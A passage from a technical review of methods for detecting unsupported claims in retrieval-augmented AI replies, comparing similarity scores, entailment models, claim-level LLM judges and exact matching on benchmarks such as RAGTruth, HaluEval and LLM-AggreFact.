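To test this, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, and paired each wrong answer with a correct one of similar length. Four embedding models placed the correct answer closer to the question 69% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate depended heavily on the type of error. It was 56.9% when the answers followed a fixed pattern, as descriptions of programming commands do, and 87.8% for explanations of how something works. Wrong explanations often borrowed words from a neighbouring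 subject, such as one that described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as correcting misfolded proteins. One person wrote all the errors, and Marín compared answers with questions instead of source documents. Still, the results suggest that similarity detects changes in vocabulary, and an error like "60 days" doesn't change the vocabulary.

### Sinha's three scores

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how many correct answers a similarity check flags when its cut-off is low enough to catch nearly all the wrong ones. The study used three scores, each of which is meant to be higher when an error is more likely. The embedding score reverses the usual similarity. For a response $r$ and retrieved documents $D$, with $\phi$ standing for the embedding model, it is

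$$S_{\text{emb}}=1-\max_{d\in D}\cos(\phi(r),\phi(d)).$$

A response with a similarity of 0.9 to its closest document therefore scores 0.1.

The entailment score uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that a document supports each sentence $r_j$ of the response. It takes the best document for each sentence and then the worst-supported sentence:

$$S_{\text{ent}}=1-\min_j\max_{d\in D}P(d\text{ entails }r_j).$$

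The word score is the share of the response's content tokens, $T_r$, that have no close match among the documents' tokens, $T_D$:

$$S_{\text{word}}=\frac{1}{|T_r|}\sum_{t\in T_r}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{t'\in T_D}\text{sim}(t,t')<0.3\right].$$

Even if "60" had no close match in the returns policy, it would be only one token among many. The final score averages the three scores, so a third of it comes from an entailment model, even though the study focuses on embeddings.

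### Choosing the cut-off by conformal calibration

Sinha set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to limit the error rate on future ones. The operator collects $n$ drafts known to contain errors, scores them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$. The operator also chooses $\alpha$, the share of errors the guardrail may miss. One of the low scores becomes the cut-off, and the guardrail flags every new draft that scores at or above it.

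Suppose ten flawed drafts have these scores:

0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.24, 0.31, 0.35, 0.40, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60

The next flawed draft's score could fall in any of 11 places: below 0.08, between two neighbouring scores, or above 0.60. If that draft comes from the same population as the ten, each place is equally likely. With the $k$-th lowest score as the cut-off, the guardrail misses the draft if its score falls in one of the lowest $k$ places, which has probability $k/11$. Missing at most 20% of errors therefore requires $k$ to be no more than $0.2\times11=2.2$. Rounding down gives $k=2$, a cut-off of 0.12 and a miss rate of $2/11\approx18\%$. Rounding up would exceed the limit, with a cut-off of 0.19 and a miss rate of $3/11\approx27\%$.

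In general, the operator uses

$$k=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor,\qquad P(S_{\text{new}}\ge s_{(k)}\mid\text{error})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

Sinha's formula rounds up, so the stated guarantee doesn't strictly hold. The difference is tiny at the study's sample sizes. With 595 flawed drafts and $\alpha=0.05$, rounding up allows a miss rate of 5.03%, while rounding down allows 4.87%.

The guarantee covers only drafts with errors. If all the shop's correct drafts score between 0.15 and 0.40, a cut-off of 0.12 flags them all, and the guardrail still meets its target for missed errors. The guarantee also no longer holds if the errors change, for example because the shop switches to a different language model.

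### False positives at 95% recall

Sinha applied the method to four datasets, aiming for 95% recall in each.

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions on similar subjects | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and descriptions of data from six models | 94.5% | 88% |
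| HaluEval | Wrong answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The check separated swapped answers perfectly and was useless on HaluEval. The two results in between, on RAGTruth and WikiBio, are based on few correct responses. RAGTruth's rate comes from 65 correct responses and has a 95% interval of 77% to 95%. About 92% of WikiBio's 238 biographies contain errors, which leaves roughly 19 without any.

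When allowed to miss more errors on HaluEval (81% recall), the check still flagged 90% of correct answers. Each score used alone flagged 98% to 100% of them. A larger embedding model from OpenAI also flagged every correct answer, and a cross-encoder flagged 99%.

An LLM judge did far better. Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the document and the response and asked for a one-word verdict. It flagged 7% of correct answers (95% interval 3.4% to 13.7%), although an appendix gives the rate as 11%. However, it caught only 67% of the errors. Sinha estimated that at the same recall, the embedding method would flag about 78% of correct answers. If a shop had 1,000 drafts, 100 of them flawed, each method would catch 67 of the flawed drafts at these rates, but the judge would also flag 63 good drafts and the similarity check would flag 702.

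Sinha concludes that similarity and entailment methods all fail and that only reasoning about the text succeeds. The study's result for a pair of entailment models fits this conclusion poorly. Their false positive rate was 57% at 93% recall, which is too high for most uses but far below 100%. This is a reason to assess entailment models separately from similarity scores.

### How HaluEval's errors arose

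Sinha used errors from HaluEval that ChatGPT had been told to make, but describes them as real, in contrast to the artificial ones made by swapping answers. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, a passage and the correct answer, and told it to write a plausible but wrong answer. ChatGPT wrote two for each question and then picked the more convincing one. For example, one question asks for the party of the man who opened a building in 1972, and ChatGPT changed "Conservative" to "Labour Party". HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people checked for errors, but Sinha used the part that pairs wrong answers with correct ones.

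The errors selected as most convincing are harder to detect than typical mistakes, so the 100% is a poor estimate of the false positive rate in ordinary use. RAGTruth is better evidence because its errors occurred while models were doing ordinary tasks, but its false positive rate of 88% is still far too high for a guardrail.

HaluEval's answers also differ in length. The instructions from Li and colleagues allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the correct one, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the dataset's wrong answers tend to be longer. In that study, simple measures of length often matched more sophisticated methods at detecting errors.

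Sinha's study didn't control for answer length, which could have distorted its scores. A correct answer of one word, such as "Conservative", has little in common with a long passage, while a wrong answer written as a full sentence can repeat much of the passage's vocabulary. This might explain why, at every cut-off that Sinha reports for HaluEval, the check flagged a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

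Marín found almost the opposite on the same dataset, HaluEval, where the similarity between question and answer reached an AUROC of 0.941. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sinha, however, compared answers with the source document rather than the question. Marín's figure also needs checking, because with two of the embedding models the average similarity between HaluEval's correct and wrong answers was only about 0.1, which is surprisingly low for answers meant to resemble each other.

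### Sinha's explanation for the failure

Sinha also reports that errors scored higher than correct text on WikiBio but lower on HaluEval, yet the study's own averages are higher for errors on both datasets. The mean score was 0.162 for errors and 0.066 for correct text on WikiBio, and 0.332 for errors and 0.302 for correct text on HaluEval.

The reported overlap between the scores of correct and wrong answers is also puzzling. Sinha reports 28% for HaluEval and 68% for WikiBio, which would make HaluEval the easier dataset. But if the scores followed bell curves with the reported means and spreads, the overlap on HaluEval would be close to 90%. Sinha doesn't explain how the overlap was measured.

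Sinha draws a broader theory from the supposed reversal. Unlike GPT-3, ChatGPT had preference training, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer a model towards answers they like. Sinha argues that this training makes errors more plausible and so hides them from similarity checks, and that the problem will grow as models improve. In a sample of 30 examples from each dataset, 73% of the WikiBio errors were invented facts, while 87% of the HaluEval errors were subtle rewordings or inferences.

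None of the experiments isolates the effect of preference training. WikiBio and HaluEval differ in the task, the source text and the way the errors arose, and ChatGPT's errors in HaluEval were subtle partly because it was told to make them plausible. A proper test would give the same questions to one model before and after preference training, and compare the errors it made without being told to.

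Marín's data suggest a simpler explanation, that shared vocabulary may be enough to hide an error. On the same 212 questions, the four embedding models did about as well on errors that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written on request (73% to 76%) as on errors made by people (69% to 78%). People make errors that are hard to detect by similarity even though they have had no preference training.

### Distances between distributions

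*Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2025) also measures the distance between a response and its source, and finds a usable signal on some datasets. The method uses the internal representations of the language model that wrote the response, with one list of numbers for each token, rather than a separate embedding model. It measures how much the distribution of these lists differs between the prompt, which includes the retrieved text, and the response.

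The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a function $k$ that is 1 for two identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. For prompt tokens $x$ and response tokens $y$,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\text{mean }k(x,x')+\text{mean }k(y,y')-2\,\text{mean }k(x,y),$$

where the first two means cover pairs of different tokens within the same text. Suppose $k$ averages 0.6 within the prompt and 0.7 within the response. If it also averages 0.6 between them, the result is $0.6+0.7-1.2=0.1$. If the average between them falls to 0.4, the result rises to 0.5.

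Longer texts can give different values by chance, so the method compares the result with 2,048 values simulated as if both collections had the same distribution. A result that is large compared with these values gets a score near 1. The method averages the scores from up to six attention heads, the parts of the model that combine information from different tokens. Oblovatny and colleagues chose the heads that best separated wrong responses from correct ones in labelled examples.

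They tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Average response length | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 17–34 tokens | 0.78–0.94 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 9–10 tokens | 0.68–0.84 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 143–267 tokens | 0.64–0.69 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 142–156 tokens | 0.53–0.60 |

The signal is strong on SQuAD but weak on RAGTruth, whose long responses are closer to what a guardrail would have to check. People labelled the errors in RAGTruth, and GPT-4o labelled those in the other two datasets. On RAGTruth's question answering, a much simpler measure based on the model's uncertainty about each token did almost as well, scoring 0.62 to 0.68.

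Choosing heads without labelled errors is possible but unreliable. When Oblovatny and colleagues chose them using SNLI, an entailment dataset, AUROC on SQuAD was 0.94 for one model and 0.54 for another. With MNLI, another entailment dataset, all three models scored between 0.40 and 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

These results are consistent with Sinha's. The internal representations can reflect how the model processed the source while writing, which an embedding of the finished text doesn't capture. An AUROC of 0.69 is also compatible with a very high false positive rate at 95% recall. The method needs access to the model's internals, so an organization that uses a model through a commercial service usually can't use it.

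### Uses for similarity scores

Similarity is a good test of whether a draft is about the right subject. Sinha's check flagged swapped answers with no false alarms, even though they came from questions on similar subjects. A shop could use the same score to stop a reply about toaster warranties from reaching the customer with the damaged kettle. The railway assistant's cut-off for questions also helps in this way, since a low score can mean that the question is off topic or that the search has failed.

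For this purpose, the operator should set the cut-off using correct drafts instead of flawed ones. If 99% of correct drafts have a similarity above 0.4, a cut-off of 0.4 wrongly rejects about 1% of them. This cut-off will catch only drafts that are far from their source, so the guardrail still has to check the claims in the others.

Marín proposes a related test for answers that ignore the source. It divides the angle between the answer and the question by the angle between the answer and the source. A ratio below 1 means that the answer is closer to the question than to the source. This might happen with "Yes, you can return a kettle with a damaged cord", which repeats the customer's words and adds nothing from the policy. The test had an average AUROC of 0.805 across five embedding models, but this was on HaluEval, where the difference in length could have raised the score.

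Sinha suggests filtering drafts with embeddings, which takes little compute, and sending only the flagged ones to a judge. On RAGTruth this would save few judge calls. A cut-off that catches 95% of the errors would also send 88% of the correct responses to the judge, and the remaining 5% of errors would reach the reader unchecked. It makes more sense to reject off-topic drafts by similarity and send all the others to the judge.

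## Comparing each claim with the reference text

Most checks that can catch the kettle draft's error about the return period work claim by claim.

### From claims to a verdict

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split each sentence of the draft into claims. The model doesn't see the reference text at this stage, so the text can't influence how it words the claims. A judge then compares every claim with every passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. For the kettle draft, the results would be as follows.

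| Claim | Returns policy | Safety sheet | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the kettle within 60 days | Contradicts | Doesn't address | Contradicted |
| The shop pays the return postage | Doesn't address | Doesn't address | Not addressed |
| The kettle is safe to use with a damaged cord | Doesn't address | Contradicts | Contradicted |

If any passage contradicts a claim, the claim counts as contradicted. Otherwise, it counts as supported if at least one passage supports it. A draft passes only if every claim is supported, so this draft fails because none of its three claims is supported.

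Many checkers return a number instead of a label. If $s(p,c)$ is the score for how well passage $p$ supports claim $c$, the usual rule for the whole draft is

$$S=\min_{c}\,\max_{p}\,s(p,c).$$

Each claim gets the score of its highest-scoring passage, and the draft gets the score of its lowest-scoring claim, as in Sinha's entailment score. Some tools instead report the share of claims that are supported. *GSAR* (2026) criticises one of them, RAGAS, for weighting claims backed by a verified value the same as those backed by general knowledge.

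The choice of rule matters when passages conflict. Suppose the search returns both the current policy and an old one that allowed 60 days. The best-passage rule accepts the 60-day claim because the old policy supports it, while Yu and colleagues' rule rejects it. But their rule could reject a correct 30-day claim if the search returned a separate policy with a 14-day limit for sale items. Their judge then reads all the passages together and can change the label, to reduce such mistakes.

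Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, weigh the strongest support against the strongest contradiction:

$$\text{score}(c)=\max_p P(p\text{ supports }c)-\max_p P(p\text{ contradicts }c).$$

The system flags the draft if any claim scores 0 or less. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores and flags the draft if the mean is 0.5 or less. If the 60-day claim had probabilities of 0.02 for support and 0.95 for contradiction, it would score −0.93, and the system would flag the draft whatever the other claims scored.

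A draft can still pass with an unsupported claim in it. Suppose the postage claim has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, so it scores 0.03. If nine other claims each score 0.97, the geometric mean is $(0.03\times0.97^9)^{1/10}\approx0.69$, and the draft passes. A guardrail that has to stop unsupported promises should therefore use the lowest score instead of the geometric mean.

### Mistakes in splitting

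Bad splitting can hide an error. If the model shortens "the kettle is safe to use with a damaged cord" to "the kettle is safe to use", a sentence in the manual about normal use will seem to support the shortened claim. Bad splitting can also cause a false alarm. Suppose a correct draft tells the customer to stop using the kettle until the shop replaces the cord, and adds "It is then safe to use." If the model rewrites the second sentence as "the kettle with the damaged cord is safe to use", the safety sheet will contradict the rewritten claim.

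Yu and colleagues instruct the model to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may" when it extracts claims from a draft. Oukelmoun and colleagues tell theirs to copy the draft's wording exactly, so that it can't silently correct an error. However, copied claims can contain pronouns that are unclear without the surrounding text. These pronouns are the main source of problems in their system because they lead to false contradictions.

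Splitting single sentences into separate facts has little measured benefit. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) tested this on LLM-AggreFact, a set of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Most of the claims were single sentences, typically with two to four facts each. Splitting them raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy only from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost. It lowered the accuracy of the researchers' own checker from 74.7% to 73.3%. Rewriting sentences to make sense alone changed 11% to 57% of them, depending on the dataset, but didn't improve any of the eight checkers tested. Tang and colleagues still expect both steps to matter for search, because a query that contains "it" instead of a name won't find the right passage.

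Splitting seems more useful for longer texts. When Oukelmoun and colleagues compared whole news summaries with whole articles, they caught 52% of the flawed summaries. When they split both the summaries and the articles, they caught at least 96%, but precision fell from 0.83 to between 0.58 and 0.64. They didn't test the two kinds of splitting separately, so either could explain the gain. For most guardrails, it is reasonable to start by checking one sentence at a time and to split sentences that contain several facts.

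### Entailment models and trained checkers

An entailment model estimates the probabilities that a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Oukelmoun and colleagues use a version of DeBERTa-v3-Large (435 million parameters) trained for this task on five datasets of labelled text pairs. It needs less than a gigabyte of memory on a consumer graphics card, but the system makes up to 31 comparisons per claim because it divides each document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts so that evidence can match a claim at any scale.

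Checking every fact separately became prominent with FActScore in 2023. FActScore splits a text into small facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports, using a language model to check each one. This takes many comparisons. According to Tang and colleagues, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

Tang and colleagues designed MiniCheck to check a whole sentence in one comparison. Training examples in which a claim depends on several sentences at once were hard to find, so they had GPT-4 write them. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined. For "the kettle has a two-year warranty", these might be "all Brewell products have a two-year warranty" and "the kettle is a Brewell product". GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another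 with one of them missing. Only the complete document supports the claim, so the checker has to learn to look for both pieces of information.

A second method started from real documents and removed sentences from them. Together the two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The resulting checker had 770 million parameters and scored 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. AlignScore, the scorer in NVIDIA's tutorial, reached 70.4%, although it was trained on 4.7 million examples. Checking the benchmark's roughly 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

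In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a question by choosing from a fixed list and attaching a probability instead of writing text. They are now among the strongest checkers and cost far less to run than general-purpose models.

### General language models as judges

A general judge needs instructions for deciding what counts as support, but no special training. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models as judges and found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one. They suspect the examples help because written instructions can't cover every borderline case.

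*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares a decision model called Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. This table's rate of wrongly rejected claims is calculated from the totals in the paper.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims it accepted | 23.2% | 14.1% |
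| Supported claims it rejected | 18.2% | 26.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

The difference in balanced accuracy between GPT-6 Astra and Jev is well within the margin of error, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to 4.5 points. But the models make different mistakes, so GPT-6 Astra is the better choice when an unsupported claim could do harm, and Jev is better when false alarms are the main concern or there are millions of claims to check. Giving GPT-6 Astra more computation for reasoning raised its balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points, but it was instructed not to write out its reasoning, so the gain might be larger with a different prompt.

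### Detectors that mark the wrong words

A word-level detector reads the passages and the whole draft, and estimates whether each word or piece of a word is part of an error. It could mark just "60" in the kettle draft, and it needs no splitting step. *LettuceDetect* (2025) describes a detector of this kind, built on ModernBERT, a compact language model that can read long inputs. Its developers trained it on RAGTruth, in which people have marked the erroneous words in thousands of responses. A reviewer can see which words are suspect, but has to find the conflicting passage without help, as Yu and colleagues point out.

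Locating an error exactly is harder than detecting that a response contains one. On a relabelled version of RAGTruth, Yu and colleagues' system had an F1 of 0.845 for deciding whether a response contained an error, but only 0.475 for marking the erroneous words. Their system works from claims instead of individual words, so a detector built to mark words might do better.

### Exact matching of numbers, names and dates

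Software can check some details without a language model. It extracts each number, name or date from the draft and looks for it in the source. For example, it flags "60" in the draft if that number isn't in the returns policy.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu et al., 2026) describes a commercial system that checks amounts copied from documents. An amount scores 0.30 if it appears exactly in the source, another 0.40 if it appears next to a label such as "Total Due", and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. An invoice total of €1,234.56 would score 1.00 if the model copied it correctly, but only 0.30, for its format and size, if the model swapped two digits and wrote €1,243.56. The system can also add up the items on the invoice and compare the sum with the total.

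This works much less well on ordinary prose. The researchers tested a simplified version on RAGTruth. On text written from structured records, its F1 was 0.776, about the same as flagging every response would have given (0.78), since their figures imply that about 64% of those responses contained an error. They describe it as a strong detector for this task, but it flagged about nine in ten of the responses without errors. Its AUROC was 0.667 on this task and below 0.58 on summaries and answers to questions. Over all three tasks it reached 0.640, compared with about 0.845 for each of two LLM judges. Averaging its score with a judge's produced slightly lower AUROCs than the judge had alone.

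In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) also tried a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On LLM-AggreFact, it caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. That was just under 0.5% of the unsupported claims and just under 0.5% of the supported ones, so the benefit and harm nearly cancelled out across the test set.

Numbers in prose often differ from the source without being wrong. A draft might give "a month" for 30 days, or a total that the source doesn't state. A wrong number can also match by accident, for instance if the policy contains "60 days" in a paragraph about gift cards. Exact matching is better reserved for values that the draft should copy unchanged, such as order numbers and prices.

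### What RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact contain

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains responses that six language models wrote from supplied text. It has 17,790 responses to 2,965 prompts, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). The models answered everyday questions, wrote summaries and described businesses from structured records. Annotators labelled each erroneous stretch of text as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle.

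The models in RAGTruth are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all several generations old. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in the question-answering part, 4.4% of GPT-4's responses and 51.2% of the smallest Llama 2's contain an error. A detector can therefore do fairly well by recognising the style of a weak model, which would not help a company that uses a single strong one. Researchers keep using RAGTruth partly because alternatives are scarce. *CORTEX* (2026) calls it the only public benchmark of its kind with human labels detailed enough for word-level tests.

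Two people labelled each response independently. According to the blogger Cobus Greyling, they agreed on whether it contained an error 91.8% of the time, and on exactly which text was wrong 78.8% of the time. But two annotators can agree because both missed the same error. When Yu and colleagues relabelled 2,675 responses, they found 1.68 times as many cases of error as in the original labels. An earlier relabelling of 408 responses increased the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, these additional errors count as false alarms, so a detector that finds them has lower measured precision.

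LLM-AggreFact combines 11 existing datasets, the original ten plus RAGTruth, which was added later. Each item has a claim, a document and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The claims come from summaries of news and conversations, answers by chatbots and search engines, and Wikipedia sentences with their cited sources. RAGTruth supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims, but each dataset counts equally in the final average, so small datasets can have a large effect. AggreFact-CNN, for example, has only 57 unsupported news summaries.

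### Errors in the labels

Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They judged 6.7% of the labels wrong and another 9.1% of the examples ambiguous. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the scores of nine checkers rose by 8 to 13 points. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth.

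These corrections may favour language models. People reviewed an example only if at least one of four models disagreed with its label and three LLM judges found the model's reasoning sound. If all four models made the same mistake as the original annotator, nobody would have noticed. Seo and colleagues did leave those four models out of the ranking.

Careful annotators also make many mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were about 77% accurate after two rounds of training. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Small differences between checkers near the top of a leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

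### The best current checkers

Hobbs and Hinson compared their system, GauntletScore, with the leading entries on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they have published the system's verdicts on every test claim so that others can check the score.

| Checker | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.5% |
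| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 78.5% |

GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the test can't show which of the top checkers is best. Progress since 2024 has been modest. On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 in Tang and colleagues' tests. The gain is almost 7 points on the Wikipedia claims but only about 1 point on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. Nimble-v4-max scores 60.4% on ExpertQA.

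GauntletScore combines three models, while the other five checkers are single decision models. Two decision models check every claim, and a more expensive general model also checks the claim unless both are confident that it is supported. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it. The expensive model was needed for about 80% of the claims, so using it selectively saved little. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the expensive model alone scored 79.6% and the full system scored 80.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

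GauntletScore's biggest lead is on AggreFact-CNN, where it scores 76.5% and the next best system 70.1%. This lead is less secure than it looks, because GauntletScore caught only 12 more of the 57 unsupported summaries than one of its decision models did alone (33 against 21). AggreFact-CNN is also one of the datasets with the most doubtful labels. In Seo and colleagues' sample from it, correcting labels and removing examples reduced the number of unsupported examples from 47 to 21.

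For a guardrail, the individual error rates matter more than the average. Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore catches 77% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 18% of supported ones. If it checked a correct draft with ten claims, and its mistakes were independent, it would have a $1-0.82^{10}\approx86\%$ chance of rejecting at least one. Mistakes within a draft are probably correlated, so the true chance is likely lower. Even so, a shop that blocked every draft with a rejected claim would block many good replies.

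### Omissions

The guardrail has to reverse the comparison to find the missing receipt requirement. It takes "the customer needs a receipt" from the policy as the claim and uses the draft as the reference text. The result is "not addressed", which here means that the draft leaves out the requirement.

The hard part is deciding which statements to look for. A returns policy may contain 50 statements, and a good reply to the customer needs only a few of them. The shop could list the requirements that every reply about returns must mention, but it would have to write and maintain a list for each subject. Even with a good list, the comparison can miss a lot, as it did with the clinical notes.

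### Evidence spread over several passages

The best-passage rule accepts a claim only if a single passage is enough to support it. The earlier claim that Acme's founder was born in France needs three passages together, so the rule would reject it even if the search had found all three.

The simplest remedy is to join the passages and compare the claim with all of them at once. However, Yu and colleagues argue that a judge can miss subtle contradictions in a long text, so their system reads short stretches first and then the whole text. In one of their examples, a claim about extending a free trial depends on three sentences, which specify the eligible plan and users and the length of the extension. No short stretch contains all three, so the first reading finds no support, and the second corrects the label. In their tests, most of the improvement came from checking separate claims against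 short stretches, and the second reading helped more on some datasets than on others.

Training can also help checkers with claims that require several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck did much worse than the best general model on such claims. When they added artificial examples of this reasoning to the training data for their own small checker, it did considerably better on these claims and no worse on the other datasets. LLM-AggreFact is a poor test of this ability. Tang and colleagues note that its claims don't require evidence from several documents, and Godbole and Jia (2025) note the same limit in *Verify with Caution*, their analysis of checkers on this benchmark.

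### Paraphrase

Making a checker stricter helps it catch changes of meaning but also makes it reject more fair paraphrases. GauntletScore is strict and accepts only 71% of the supported Wikipedia claims, while one of its decision models alone accepts 88%. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents examine a sample of its errors, and most of the wrong rejections involved a reasonable paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. In 9 of the 16 wrong rejections, both decision models had judged the whole claim correctly, but checking its parts separately made the system too strict.

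Requiring two models to agree before evidence counts against a claim makes the system somewhat less strict. With this rule, GauntletScore wrongly rejected 17.5% of supported claims, compared with 20.3% for the expensive model alone, but it also caught slightly fewer unsupported claims. Approximate matching of values, which Răduță and colleagues combined with arithmetic checks, raised F1 on RAGTruth only from 0.551 to 0.556.

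People also disagree about paraphrase. Seo and colleagues describe a claim about the "Red Devils" that is checked against an article about "United". Both are names for the football club Manchester United, but an annotator who doesn't follow football might mark the claim as unsupported. About 20% of the study's ambiguous examples depended on background knowledge like this, and another 10% on how precise a number had to be. A team can decide such cases for its own guardrail by putting examples in the judge's prompt, such as one that accepts "a month" for 30 days and another that rejects "five weeks".

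## Whether reference text improves the detection of factual errors

Benchmarks such as LLM-AggreFact give every checker the reference text, so they can rank checkers but can't show how much the text contributes. To measure that, researchers have to run the same checker on the same outputs with and without the text. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for patient messages, using past replies as the reference text. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, made it on seven public datasets, using mostly source documents.

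### The same judge with and without the source

One example comes from RAGTruth. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the retrieved passages didn't answer the question. A judge read this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong with it. When given the passages, the same judge flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

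The clearest numbers come from Kumar and colleagues, who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges of 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 100 from each of its 11 datasets. Without the reference documents, the three models had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587, not much better than guessing. With the documents, they scored 0.775 to 0.795. Using a stronger model did not make up for missing documents. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but without the documents it scored only 0.012 higher.

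Providing the documents lowered both the false positive and false negative rates. For Gemini, the false positive rate fell from 43% to 15%, and recall, calculated from the balanced accuracies, rose from about 58% to 74%.

Part of this gain follows from the task, because LLM-AggreFact's labels record whether a document supports a claim, and no judge can reliably tell that without the document. The result shows that a guardrail needs the source to detect departures from it, but not that the source helps a judge to recognise false statements.

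HaluEval's general-knowledge questions are a better test of whether reference text helps, because each has one correct answer. Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the prompt contained the question and the answer, and 0.852 when it also contained a passage with the relevant facts. But it was 0.790 when the prompt contained only the answer. The two prompts without the passage also differed in wording, so their scores aren't exactly comparable. Still, nobody can check an answer like "Labour Party" without knowing the question, so Gemini was probably using some other clue, such as the greater length of HaluEval's wrong answers. This makes the true benefit of the passage hard to estimate from this dataset.

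The source text made little difference on some tasks. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's conversations and from 0.689 to 0.700 on its summaries of long documents, and both gains were within the margin of error. For translations from English, adding the English text lowered recall by 7 points for German and 11 points for Russian. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the English text made the judge focus on meaning rather than on other faults in a language it handles less well.

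### How the scoring affects recall

In the RAGTruth experiments, whether the source text helped Gemini find errors depended on the scoring method. Judges described errors in their own words, so software had to decide whether each description referred to an error that annotators had marked. With the main method, which used a small language model to decide, Gemini found 65% of 562 marked errors without the source and 91% with it. A stricter method, which looked for overlap with the text that the judge quoted, showed no gain, with 95% found without the source and 92% with it.

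The strict method gives credit to a judge that quotes almost everything, even if its complaint is about something else. This favours the judge without the source, because that judge complains more. The small model, on the other hand, could give credit too easily. A second language model reached the same decision in 92% of the cases without the source and 96% of those with it, but no person checked either model's decisions.

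RAGTruth's own scoring method avoids the problem by measuring how much of the quoted text overlaps with the marked errors, and it penalises a judge for quoting too much. On a sample of 300 answers, giving the judges the source raised their F1 from 0.185–0.217 to 0.336–0.476. It also reduced the share of text they flagged as wrong in error-free answers from 73–80% to 25–57%. The reduction in false alarms is therefore better established than the gain in recall.

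The same pattern appeared in FRANK, a dataset of news summaries with a human label for each sentence. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the wrong sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769, entirely because Gemini flagged fewer correct sentences.

### Wrong documents and irrelevant passages

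A search can return the wrong document, so Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when the judge receives one. They replaced each RAGTruth answer's source with a source of similar length from another answer.

| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 12.4 |
| The answer and a wrong document | 76% | 20.9 |
| The answer and its source | 92% | 7.5 |

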